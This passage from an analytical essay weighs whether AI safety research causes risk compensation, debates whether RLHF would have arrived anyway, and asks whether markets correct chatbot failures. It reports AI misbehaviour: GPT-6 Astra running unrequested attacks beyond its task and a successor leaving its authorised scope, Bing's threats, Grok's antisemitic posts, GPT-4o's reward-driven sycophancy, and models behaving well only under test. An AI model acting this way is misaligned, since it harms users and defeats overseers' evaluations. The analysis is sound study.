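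This doesn't happen at the model's performance boundary, where more performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety are likely to be there already, so a safety improvement always reduces their risk. More careful companies may be well short of the boundary, and a small improvement may just move them closer to it. Several small improvements could therefore achieve nothing until alignment became cheap enough for these companies to reach the boundary. After that, each further improvement would reduce the risk.

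The model assumes that a safety improvement doesn't move the performance boundary. That may be false for methods with a negative alignment tax, which also make systems more capable. If the boundary does move, Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation, though probably less than among companies far from the boundary.

The two models differ on how often safety work makes things worse. In the one-company model, it raises risk whenever the company prefers life without AI to a catastrophe, which is presumably the usual case. In the model of competing companies, total risk rises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The one-company result also depends on its assumptions, especially that the company can always gain by adding capability. Together the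 models are good reason to subtract something from s, but they don't show how much.

### How rivalry changes the result

Hostility between competitors also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states racing to use a new technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, use a weaker version it already understands, or use the most powerful version and risk a disaster that harms both. Making the powerful version safer can raise the total risk, because a state that would have used the weaker version may switch to the powerful one.

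Once the powerful version is safe enough, further improvements always reduce the risk. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner because they need less reassurance before they use the powerful version. Safety research is therefore less likely to backfire between enemies than between mild rivals, although enmity itself never makes the race safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

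Cheaper computing differs from a cheaper safety method because a company can use it to improve performance as well as safety. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), cheaper computing makes identical competitors less safe if θ is greater than α/β. Here α is how quickly safety improves with the computing used for it, β is how quickly performance improves with computing, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

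For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, θ is 1.5, and a developer has 9 to 1 odds of avoiding a disaster. If it uses four times as much computing for both safety and performance, the odds fall to about 6.4 to 1. If θ were 0.5, they would rise to about 12.7 to 1. Alignment research that kept safety from getting so much harder as performance improved could therefore make cheap computing lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it.

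Safety research can also affect whether companies race at all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, up to a maximum speed of 1, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. If both firms start at the threshold and pace themselves to stay there, they advance at speed g. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 speeds them up by the same amount. They use all the extra safety progress to move faster, much as Critch expects, but the risk stays at zero because the threshold rises as fast as their capability.

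If they race instead, capability's lead over safety grows at a rate of 1 − g. The same research cuts that rate from 0.5 to 0.2, so the public is safer at any given date.

Faster safety progress also makes pacing more attractive. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. Firms can keep pacing only if the hazard is at least (1 − g) × (2 − 1). Constant racing is no longer an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm wants to change) if the hazard is above (1 − g) × 2. With a hazard of 0.45, firms won't keep pacing when g is 0.5, because the hazard would need to be at least 0.5. When g is 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't.

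The effect is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and rises gradually as capability pulls ahead of safety. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. The firms in the model also know exactly where the threshold is. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its progress for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices.

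Better safety may help considerably even without pacing, though slowing the race helps much more in Gan's scenario. There, making every company use 25% of its computing for safety, up from 5%, lowers the racing risk from 75% to 53.6%, while a shared rule that stretches development to 69 months lowers it to 4.1%.

### Evidence from drivers and from an experiment

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from outside AI. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The post adds that the evidence for this seems especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where drivers compete directly. By contrast, Modeling Cooperation says that people usually lose only part of the benefit of safety technologies such as seat belts and bicycle helmets.

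Drivers are only loosely comparable to AI companies. A driver can feel whether new brakes work and may die in a crash if he relies on them too much. An AI company may not know how well a safety method works, and it bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Bearing only part of the harm could reduce risk compensation, because a company that wasn't worried enough to hold back has less restraint to give up.

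*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people's choices more directly by having participants compete in a simplified AI race and choose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, not on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. If company leaders behave similarly, a method that lowers risk won't lead them to take more risks, and most of its safety benefit will remain. But leaders may behave differently, because they have to fear a real catastrophe and answer to shareholders.

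### OpenAI's two Astra decisions

In September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. It still released the model, but planned to give only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

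OpenAI seems to have followed Christiano's rule, since it gave up some usefulness for safety instead of waiting until it could offer everything to everyone. But its decision also fits Critch's rule if it applied a fixed safety level to each version separately. The public version may have met that level with its restrictions, while the unrestricted version did not. In that case, the restrictions are a safety method that brought the public release forward.

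The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous hacking requests. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Better protections may have made OpenAI willing to release a model that is more dangerous without them, an effect known as risk compensation. But the test counted only completed attacks, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried as often and failed more.

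OpenAI made the opposite choice about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The model's unreliability seems to have been enough to stop its release, as Critch would expect.

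But Christiano's company might have done the same. If GPT-6.1 Astra scored 10 for capability and 5 for reliability, it would fail Critch's rule because 5 is less than 8, and Christiano's because the total of 15 is less than 16. A model that scored 10 and 7 would fail only Critch's rule, so Critch's company would hold it back and Christiano's would release it. Nobody outside OpenAI has scores like these. OpenAI may also have raised its standards after its agents' attacks on other companies that summer.

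Neither decision shows what OpenAI would have done with a better safety method. If OpenAI finds a way to keep GPT-6.1 Astra within its scope and then releases the model, outsiders could run the same reliability tests on it and on the original Astra. Similar scores would fit Critch's rule. Higher scores for GPT-6.1 Astra would favour Christiano's, unless OpenAI had raised its minimum in the meantime.

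## Whether human-feedback training would have been developed anyway

People on both sides of the argument about replaceability cite the history of RLHF, because it is the closest available substitute for rerunning a company's history without a particular safety method. Safety researchers did much of the early work on RLHF, and companies then built it into their main products. If companies would have developed and adopted RLHF at about the same time anyway, those researchers added little. If not, the researchers changed how companies train AI, but they also made AI products more attractive and may have brought dangerous systems closer.

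### From Atari games to ChatGPT

An early version of RLHF taught AI agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips and asked which they preferred. They used the answers to train a reward model, and the reward model to train the agent. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, were partly motivated by safety, because an agent trained on a simple formula for a complicated goal may score well without doing what the designer wanted.

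OpenAI's safety researchers then moved to language models. Geoffrey Irving's team finished its first project of this kind in 2019. Christiano took over the team, and its next project, on summarising text, worked well enough to seem ready for products. Some members began applying the method to products. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT that November, it called the chatbot a sibling of InstructGPT. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI had used the same training methods but collected the data differently.

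### Christiano's account

Christiano defended this work two months later in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps helped by other AI systems, rate a model's actions, and to train the model towards the highly rated ones. He expected simple versions to have problems, because the consequences of actions are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in these deeper problems. He worked on RLHF to show that it was practical and to get people working on what would go wrong next.

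He also wanted it as a component of more ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate while a person judges, because these also need a way to train on scarce human judgements. To show that debate works better than plain RLHF, a researcher needs a working version of RLHF for comparison.

Christiano thought somebody was certain to develop RLHF sooner or later, and that this became more certain as it became more commercially useful. If companies never adopted it, he thought the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. He gave the example of John Schulman, who led the team that built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought Schulman would have done so even without the earlier work on RLHF, and would then have used RLHF or something equally good.

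Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work he had hoped RLHF would make possible didn't work well on GPT-3, and seemed to start working only on later models. He had expected debate, and methods that split a problem into parts, to give interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but now thought he had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for other people to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked better with small models. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact.

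### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF wasn't inevitable. He said that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline in that time. He did not count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

The gap was actually longer, since GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. The gap is a poor measure of how long rivals would have taken to develop RLHF, even though its length seems to strengthen his case. RLHF improves a language model that is already good, so a company that took two years to match GPT-3 had little use for it before then. Rivals also had not yet seen how much a popular chatbot was worth.

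Habryka wasn't persuaded by the example of Schulman either. He believed Schulman was partly motivated by safety and would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano and his colleagues hadn't influenced.

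Schulman's recollections give each of them some support. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that he redirected his team to language models after GPT-3, as Christiano had said. He had also helped to invent PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, so he already had half of the method. But when Kara Manke of UC Berkeley asked how he got the idea of using RLHF for ChatGPT, he credited the safety team's papers and said he "decided to jump on the bandwagon". A reinforcement-learning expert who took up language models in 2020 would probably have tried reinforcement learning on them, but without those papers he might have needed a year or more to find a version that worked.

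### How much difference each side thinks it made

Habryka and Christiano both estimated how much ChatGPT had accelerated AI. Their figures cover different things, so their disagreement is smaller than it looks.

| Question | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| How much did ChatGPT add to investment in AI? | About $10 billion | Probably agrees, if total investment is $200–500 billion |
| How much sooner will powerful AI arrive because of ChatGPT's release? | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
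| How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF? | At least half | Little, since supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect |
| How much sooner will it arrive because of Christiano's own work at OpenAI in 2017–2020? | No figure | A few days |

Christiano at first found $10 billion totally unreasonable. Habryka then explained that he was counting all spending on AI, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft, and put the total at $200–500 billion. On that definition, ChatGPT had raised investment by 2–5%, and Christiano was probably happy to agree. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year.

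Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka's figure is higher still because he saw some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Microsoft and Google. Most of the gap between the two estimates therefore comes from guesses about how investment and competition affect AI progress, which even a complete history of RLHF wouldn't settle.

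These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF was only part of that product. If RLHF accounted for half of ChatGPT's effect, Habryka's figures would give 4–8 weeks. If it accounted for a tenth, Christiano's would give one to three days.

The estimates also need to be corrected for replaceability. Christiano thought it made more sense to ask how many dollars ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long, than to treat the whole $10 billion as new. People had underestimated language models, and he expected them to realize this anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, so on his view the publicity arrived only a few months early. But because OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 too, its release shows how soon something would have replaced ChatGPT, not how soon anyone would have replaced RLHF.

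### The inevitability dilemma

Another commenter argued to Christiano that if people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities.

Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters even if somebody would eventually have done it. By the commenter's reasoning, making language models bigger had no effect on the arrival of AGI, because other people would have done so for other purposes. He thinks the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. If the work on human-feedback training did speed up capabilities, its benefits could still outweigh that harm.

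This is a good reply, but if Christiano counts a year of earlier safety research as a benefit, he also has to count a year of earlier sales as a harm. The benefit and the harm can differ greatly in size. Suppose the work brought RLHF forward by a year, which let researchers start on debate six months sooner, and brought dangerous AI forward by a week. Researchers would gain about 25 weeks overall. But if debate doesn't work until models are 100 times larger, they gain nothing from the early start and still lose the week. So Christiano's concession about model size weakens his case more than the dilemma does.

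The claim about doing things differently is harder to test. Christiano wanted to steer people away from improvised fixes and towards a cleaner method, in which developers can change what they reward. Some safety researchers also hoped to move companies from fully automated rewards, such as points for winning a game, to human judgement. If they succeeded, their work could have lasting value even if a cruder method would have arrived just as soon without it. But nobody knows which cruder method companies would have chosen, or how hard it would have been to replace later.

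### Whether others had the same idea

Independent invention is usually the best evidence that a discovery would have happened anyway, and the basic idea behind RLHF easily meets that standard. Christiano and colleagues said in 2017 that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, and that they collected feedback much as Wilson and colleagues had in 2012. They also cited many other researchers who had trained agents on human ratings or rankings. Their main contribution was to make the idea work with deep learning on much harder tasks. The earlier papers had used small problems, often with hand-coded features.

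Other groups also applied human feedback to language. Ouyang and colleagues list work by such groups between 2016 and 2020 that used it as a reward in translation, dialogue and story writing, among other tasks. The idea would therefore very likely have survived without OpenAI's safety team. This earlier work is weaker evidence that someone else would have combined the pieces into one general-purpose assistant by 2022.

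In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, DeepMind published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF. Habryka could fairly reply that this work wasn't independent, since DeepMind staff had co-written the 2017 paper and Irving had moved there from OpenAI.

However, excluding everyone connected to the early work leaves out the people most likely to have invented RLHF without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind employed many of the researchers who knew both reinforcement learning and language models. Their connections show how the idea spread, but if nobody had written the 2017 paper, they would still have had the same skills and a growing commercial reason to use them.

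### Whether supervised training was good enough

If a cheaper method would have produced nearly the same products, RLHF made little commercial difference, whoever invented it. The obvious candidate is supervised training, in which a model imitates good answers that people have written. OpenAI used this method alone for the early InstructGPT models that customers tried.

Ouyang and colleagues directly compared RLHF with supervised training. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of an equally large supervised model about 73% of the time, so RLHF made an improvement that users could notice. But a supervised model also beat the original GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt.

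The quality of the supervised data also mattered a lot. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of existing language tasks to which other researchers had added instructions. The FLAN version won about 30% of comparisons against OpenAI's supervised model, and the T0 version won about 27%. Public datasets tend to contain tasks that a computer can grade, such as classifying text and answering questions. These made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A company without RLHF could have closed some of the gap by studying its customers and paying for better examples.

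Cost wouldn't have kept rivals away from either method. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations a second). Training the supervised model took 4.9, and training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took 60, less than 2% of the GPT-3 figure. People's time was an extra expense.

Christiano relied on a later comparison between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. He had seen tests suggesting that the newer model, which used RLHF, was only modestly better. But according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022), the older model had learned from highly scored samples of model output as well as from human demonstrations. Training on highly scored samples is already partway to RLHF, so the comparison shows how much the reinforcement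 learning added and probably understates how much OpenAI gained from collecting human ratings.

Schulman's view falls between Habryka's and Christiano's. Patel asked him whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tool for customising models. Schulman said that if the tool had offered GPT-3.5, a single round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough, but several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers could have come "pretty close", though this would have been "non-trivial". He also thought that putting a chat interface on an instruction-following model OpenAI had released shortly before ChatGPT would have come fairly close. That model had also used reinforcement learning, so this example shows only that the chat training was replaceable.

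Much of the argument depends on why ChatGPT became popular. Christiano mainly credited its free, simple interface and said that it talked directly to the public, who hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become. One commenter disagreed because he had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. Schulman told Manke that the chatbot was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and perhaps made things up just rarely enough to be acceptable. About 30 or 40 friends and family members had tested it beforehand, and none raved about it. If OpenAI couldn't predict ChatGPT's success from a working version, rival companies had little reason to build a similar chatbot.

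### Bing as an accidental experiment

Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for its hostile replies in February 2023, and for a while it looked like a test of what happens without RLHF. Habryka relied on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had used the next best method. If that was right, he argued, that method had produced a commercially unviable product, and RLHF had mattered a lot. A commenter added in reply that average scores on ordinary questions are a poor guide to how a chatbot handles people trying to make it misbehave, which matters a great deal to a large company. Habryka agreed that this was basically his point.

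Bing and ChatGPT differed in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question. One commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Bing badly, because Bing repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA chatbot did not, even though neither of those had used RLHF. Bing also read web pages while it answered, and some users planted pages to influence it. A fair test would give two teams the same model, budget and search tool, let only one of them use reinforcement learning, and then invite the public to attack both chatbots. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to repair Bing with more supervised training alone, its failures would remain much worse than ChatGPT's. Testing that prediction would give better evidence than Bing's behavior had so far, because the rest of the product would stay roughly the same.

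### How quickly other companies followed

ChatGPT showed that a chatbot could attract a huge audience, and within eight months other companies were using RLHF to train their own. By July 2023, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), RLHF was a key part of training Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat, as well as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Google and Meta are much closer to the unconnected organisations that Habryka had asked for.

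But they were following a published method that had just produced a famous product. Eight months is therefore evidence about how long a large company takes to copy RLHF, and inventing it would presumably take longer. Google's earlier choices are more informative. Well before ChatGPT, it had strong language models and a chatbot, which it chose to train with supervised learning even though OpenAI had been publishing papers on RLHF for years. This fits Christiano's prediction that companies would use something cruder until they needed something better, and Habryka's claim that nobody else was about to produce ChatGPT.

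Companies soon began to replace parts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Meta used it for its Llama 3 models the following year. Reinforcement learning was evidently less essential than it had seemed, though human comparisons remained useful. But DPO doesn't show that companies would have found a substitute on their own, because its inventors derived it from the mathematics of RLHF.

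### How long the delay might have been

The evidence suggests that companies would very likely have RLHF, or something like it, by now even if safety researchers had ignored it. The idea was old, the computing was cheap, and the commercial reward was large once anyone noticed it. The early work very likely saved some time, though, since Schulman built on it and Google didn't use the method for its chatbot until after ChatGPT. A delay of one to three years without it would fit this evidence, but so would six months if Schulman had come up with the method quickly.

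The length of the delay matters less for direct protection than for later research. P0 is the chance that companies would have been using RLHF by the time of a catastrophe even without the early research. It might have been low for a catastrophe in late 2022, but for one in the 2030s it was close to 1, even judged from 2017. So a researcher who expected the danger that late couldn't justify spending several years on RLHF by the protection it would give.

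Even if human-feedback training would have been developed anyway, a researcher who worked on it could still justify the work by what people learned from having it early. Christiano argues that people learned how to turn an idea into a working system and could study real failures of human feedback instead of speculating about them. Some of these gains didn't depend on debate working with small models. A researcher considering a similar project now could ask which experiments an earlier version would make possible, and whether today's models are good enough for them.

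## Whether customers and publicity correct what chatbots do wrong

Critch expected the public to get angry about failures that are obviously an AI company's fault, and the company to respond. If that happens reliably, safety researchers can leave such failures to product teams. But somebody first has to notice a failure and object to it. Users notice and dislike threatening messages, but when they notice a chatbot taking their side in every argument, many of them like it. Other failures never reach them, such as a model behaving well only during testing.

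The market should be best at correcting chatbots that send threatening messages, since the person who receives one can complain, tell a journalist or switch to another chatbot. Microsoft and xAI both faced failures of this kind.

### Bing's threats

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023, and early users soon began posting its stranger replies online. The full title of *Bing* (Willison, 2023) quotes one of them: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". According to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such cases, the chatbot told The Verge that it had secretly controlled its developers' webcams. It also told Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, that it loved him and that he and his wife didn't love each other. Roose wrote that the exchange unsettled him so much he couldn't sleep, as GeekWire reported.

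Eight days after the launch, Microsoft offered two explanations for Bing's bizarre behavior. In *The new Bing & Edge*, it said the problems tended to come in sessions of 15 or more questions, because long sessions could confuse the model. The model also sometimes copied the user's tone, according to Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*. A few days later, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. It said the vast majority of people found their answer within five questions, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

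The limit was quick and easy to impose, but it didn't change the model. Suppose a chatbot never goes wrong in the first five questions of a session, but goes wrong in a tenth of the sessions that reach 15. A five-question limit would eliminate the failures without making the model any less faulty. Microsoft may also have made deeper repairs, since it told Fortune (2023) that it had updated the service several times in response to feedback. It also said it would explore raising the limits, which it could do safely only if something else had improved.

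### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on his social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without being asked to. According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company installed an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July and disabled the public chatbot after 16 hours. People could still talk to Grok privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

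xAI's staff experimented with Grok's instructions to find out which ones were responsible, and blamed three lines that the update had brought back by mistake. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to sound human and keep the reply engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, a chatbot that follows the last two will tend to produce more hate speech. xAI removed the old code and published Grok's new system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each conversation.

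More than two years earlier, Microsoft had identified Bing's copying of users' tone as a fault. That publicity evidently didn't stop another company from telling its chatbot to do the same. An engaging chatbot that matches its users' mood is presumably good for business most of the time.

Musk blamed the data instead. In a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", meaning the large model that a company trains before adding instructions. Both accounts may be right. The instructions could have brought out something that Grok had learned from its data, in which case deleting the instructions would make it appear less often without removing it.

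Later evidence fits this explanation. Between August and October 2025, after xAI's repair, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six companies' models in more than 25,000 chats. In ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), Anthropic's Claude came first with 80 points out of 100. Grok came last with 21, behind Meta's Llama with 31, according to Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* (2026). The ADL measured how well models recognise and rebut prejudice and extremism, which is harder than refraining from praising Hitler. It also counted hostility to Zionism, and people disagree about when that is prejudice. So Grok's low score doesn't prove that the fault behind the July posts survived the repair.

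In November, though, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus. The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reported that the post was still up after a million views. Grok later posted that the reply was wrong and had been removed, and when the Associated Press tested the chatbot that Friday, its answers about Auschwitz appeared accurate (Newsday carried the report). A similar failure had recurred in another language four months after an apology and a rebuilt system, and the answer that improved was again the one people had complained about.

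### What bad publicity cost

Six days after Grok's posts about Hitler, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. CBS News' *Pentagon to start using Grok as part of a $200 million contract* reported that the agreement opened the way for Grok's use across the federal government. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had no such scandal, got contracts with the same ceiling on the same day, according to AFP's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* (2025).

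The posts weren't bad enough to stop a sale that was already close. Officials had probably settled most of the terms before the posts appeared, so the contract doesn't show how they would have chosen a month later. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the department to question the award (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, 2025). xAI was a private company, so it had no daily share price to reflect what investors thought.

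Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, after an advertisement for its Bard chatbot turned out to contain a factual error about a telescope. Microsoft had presented the new Bing the day before, and investors may have been worried mostly about competition in search. A week later, Willison noted that Microsoft's own demonstration had also been full of errors. Investors had reacted to the error that became famous first, so the fall in Alphabet's value was poor evidence of which chatbot was more accurate.

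### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Customers' own approval can cause a chatbot to flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the update made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Like other human ratings, this signal can favour agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that was limiting sycophancy.

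Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 7 on the main signal and 4 with users, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 6.4 to 5.8. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 5.5, even though neither answer has changed and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

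The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI quickly corrected a failure that users had apparently enjoyed, probably in part because the ratings and the complaints measured different things. A user who clicks thumbs-up judges one answer, perhaps seconds after reading it. Someone who sees the same chatbot praise several bad ideas in a week, or sees other people's conversations online, can recognise a habit. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The flattery had also become extreme enough for people to recognise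 it. A milder version might have pleased the same users without provoking any backlash, so publicity limits extreme sycophancy but may do little about milder forms.

Customers pushed in the opposite direction in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some of the users who protested missed the model's warmth, and others had built their work around it. They weren't defending the April update, which had been gone for months. But a company that wants to replace a model for safety reasons could meet the same resistance, which in this case kept the old model available to paying customers for about six months.

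### Experiments on flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a series of experiments that directly tested whether people prefer a chatbot that takes their side. They first measured how common this behaviour was in 11 models. On average, the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

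The Decoder reported one example in which somebody had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The first also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the second varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of approving replies compared with disapproving ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

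| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of using the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying warmth | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying apparent author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

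The approving replies made people more stubborn. In their messages to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of participants who had read approving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproving ones. Yet people rated the approving replies more highly. They also trusted the approving chatbot more, by 6–9% in the first and third experiments, and often called it "objective" or "fair".

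In the first experiment, a warmer style had no significant effect on how people rated the quality of the replies or on whether they expected to come back. This gives little support to the idea that a company could keep its customers by delivering criticism in a friendlier voice. Telling people that an AI had written a reply didn't protect them from its influence. It influenced them as much as the same reply attributed to a human, even though they rated it lower.

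However, the design probably exaggerates how much an honest chatbot would lose. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report instructing the disapproving chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared approval with condemnation. Nobody sells a chatbot that condemns its users like this, and a good adviser would often say that both people in a quarrel had a point. The researchers had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They also measured what people said they would do after one conversation, not whether they renewed a subscription.

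Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy. The evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that a company that measures satisfaction one answer at a time will get more sycophancy than its users would want if they could see the whole pattern. How much more depends on whether anyone shows users that pattern.

### When somebody else bears the harm

A user can also enjoy a product while it harms someone else. Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok to make fake images of others undressed. DW reported that X restricted the feature after a public backlash, and that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether. The pressure came from governments and the general public, and customers' demand had helped cause the problem.

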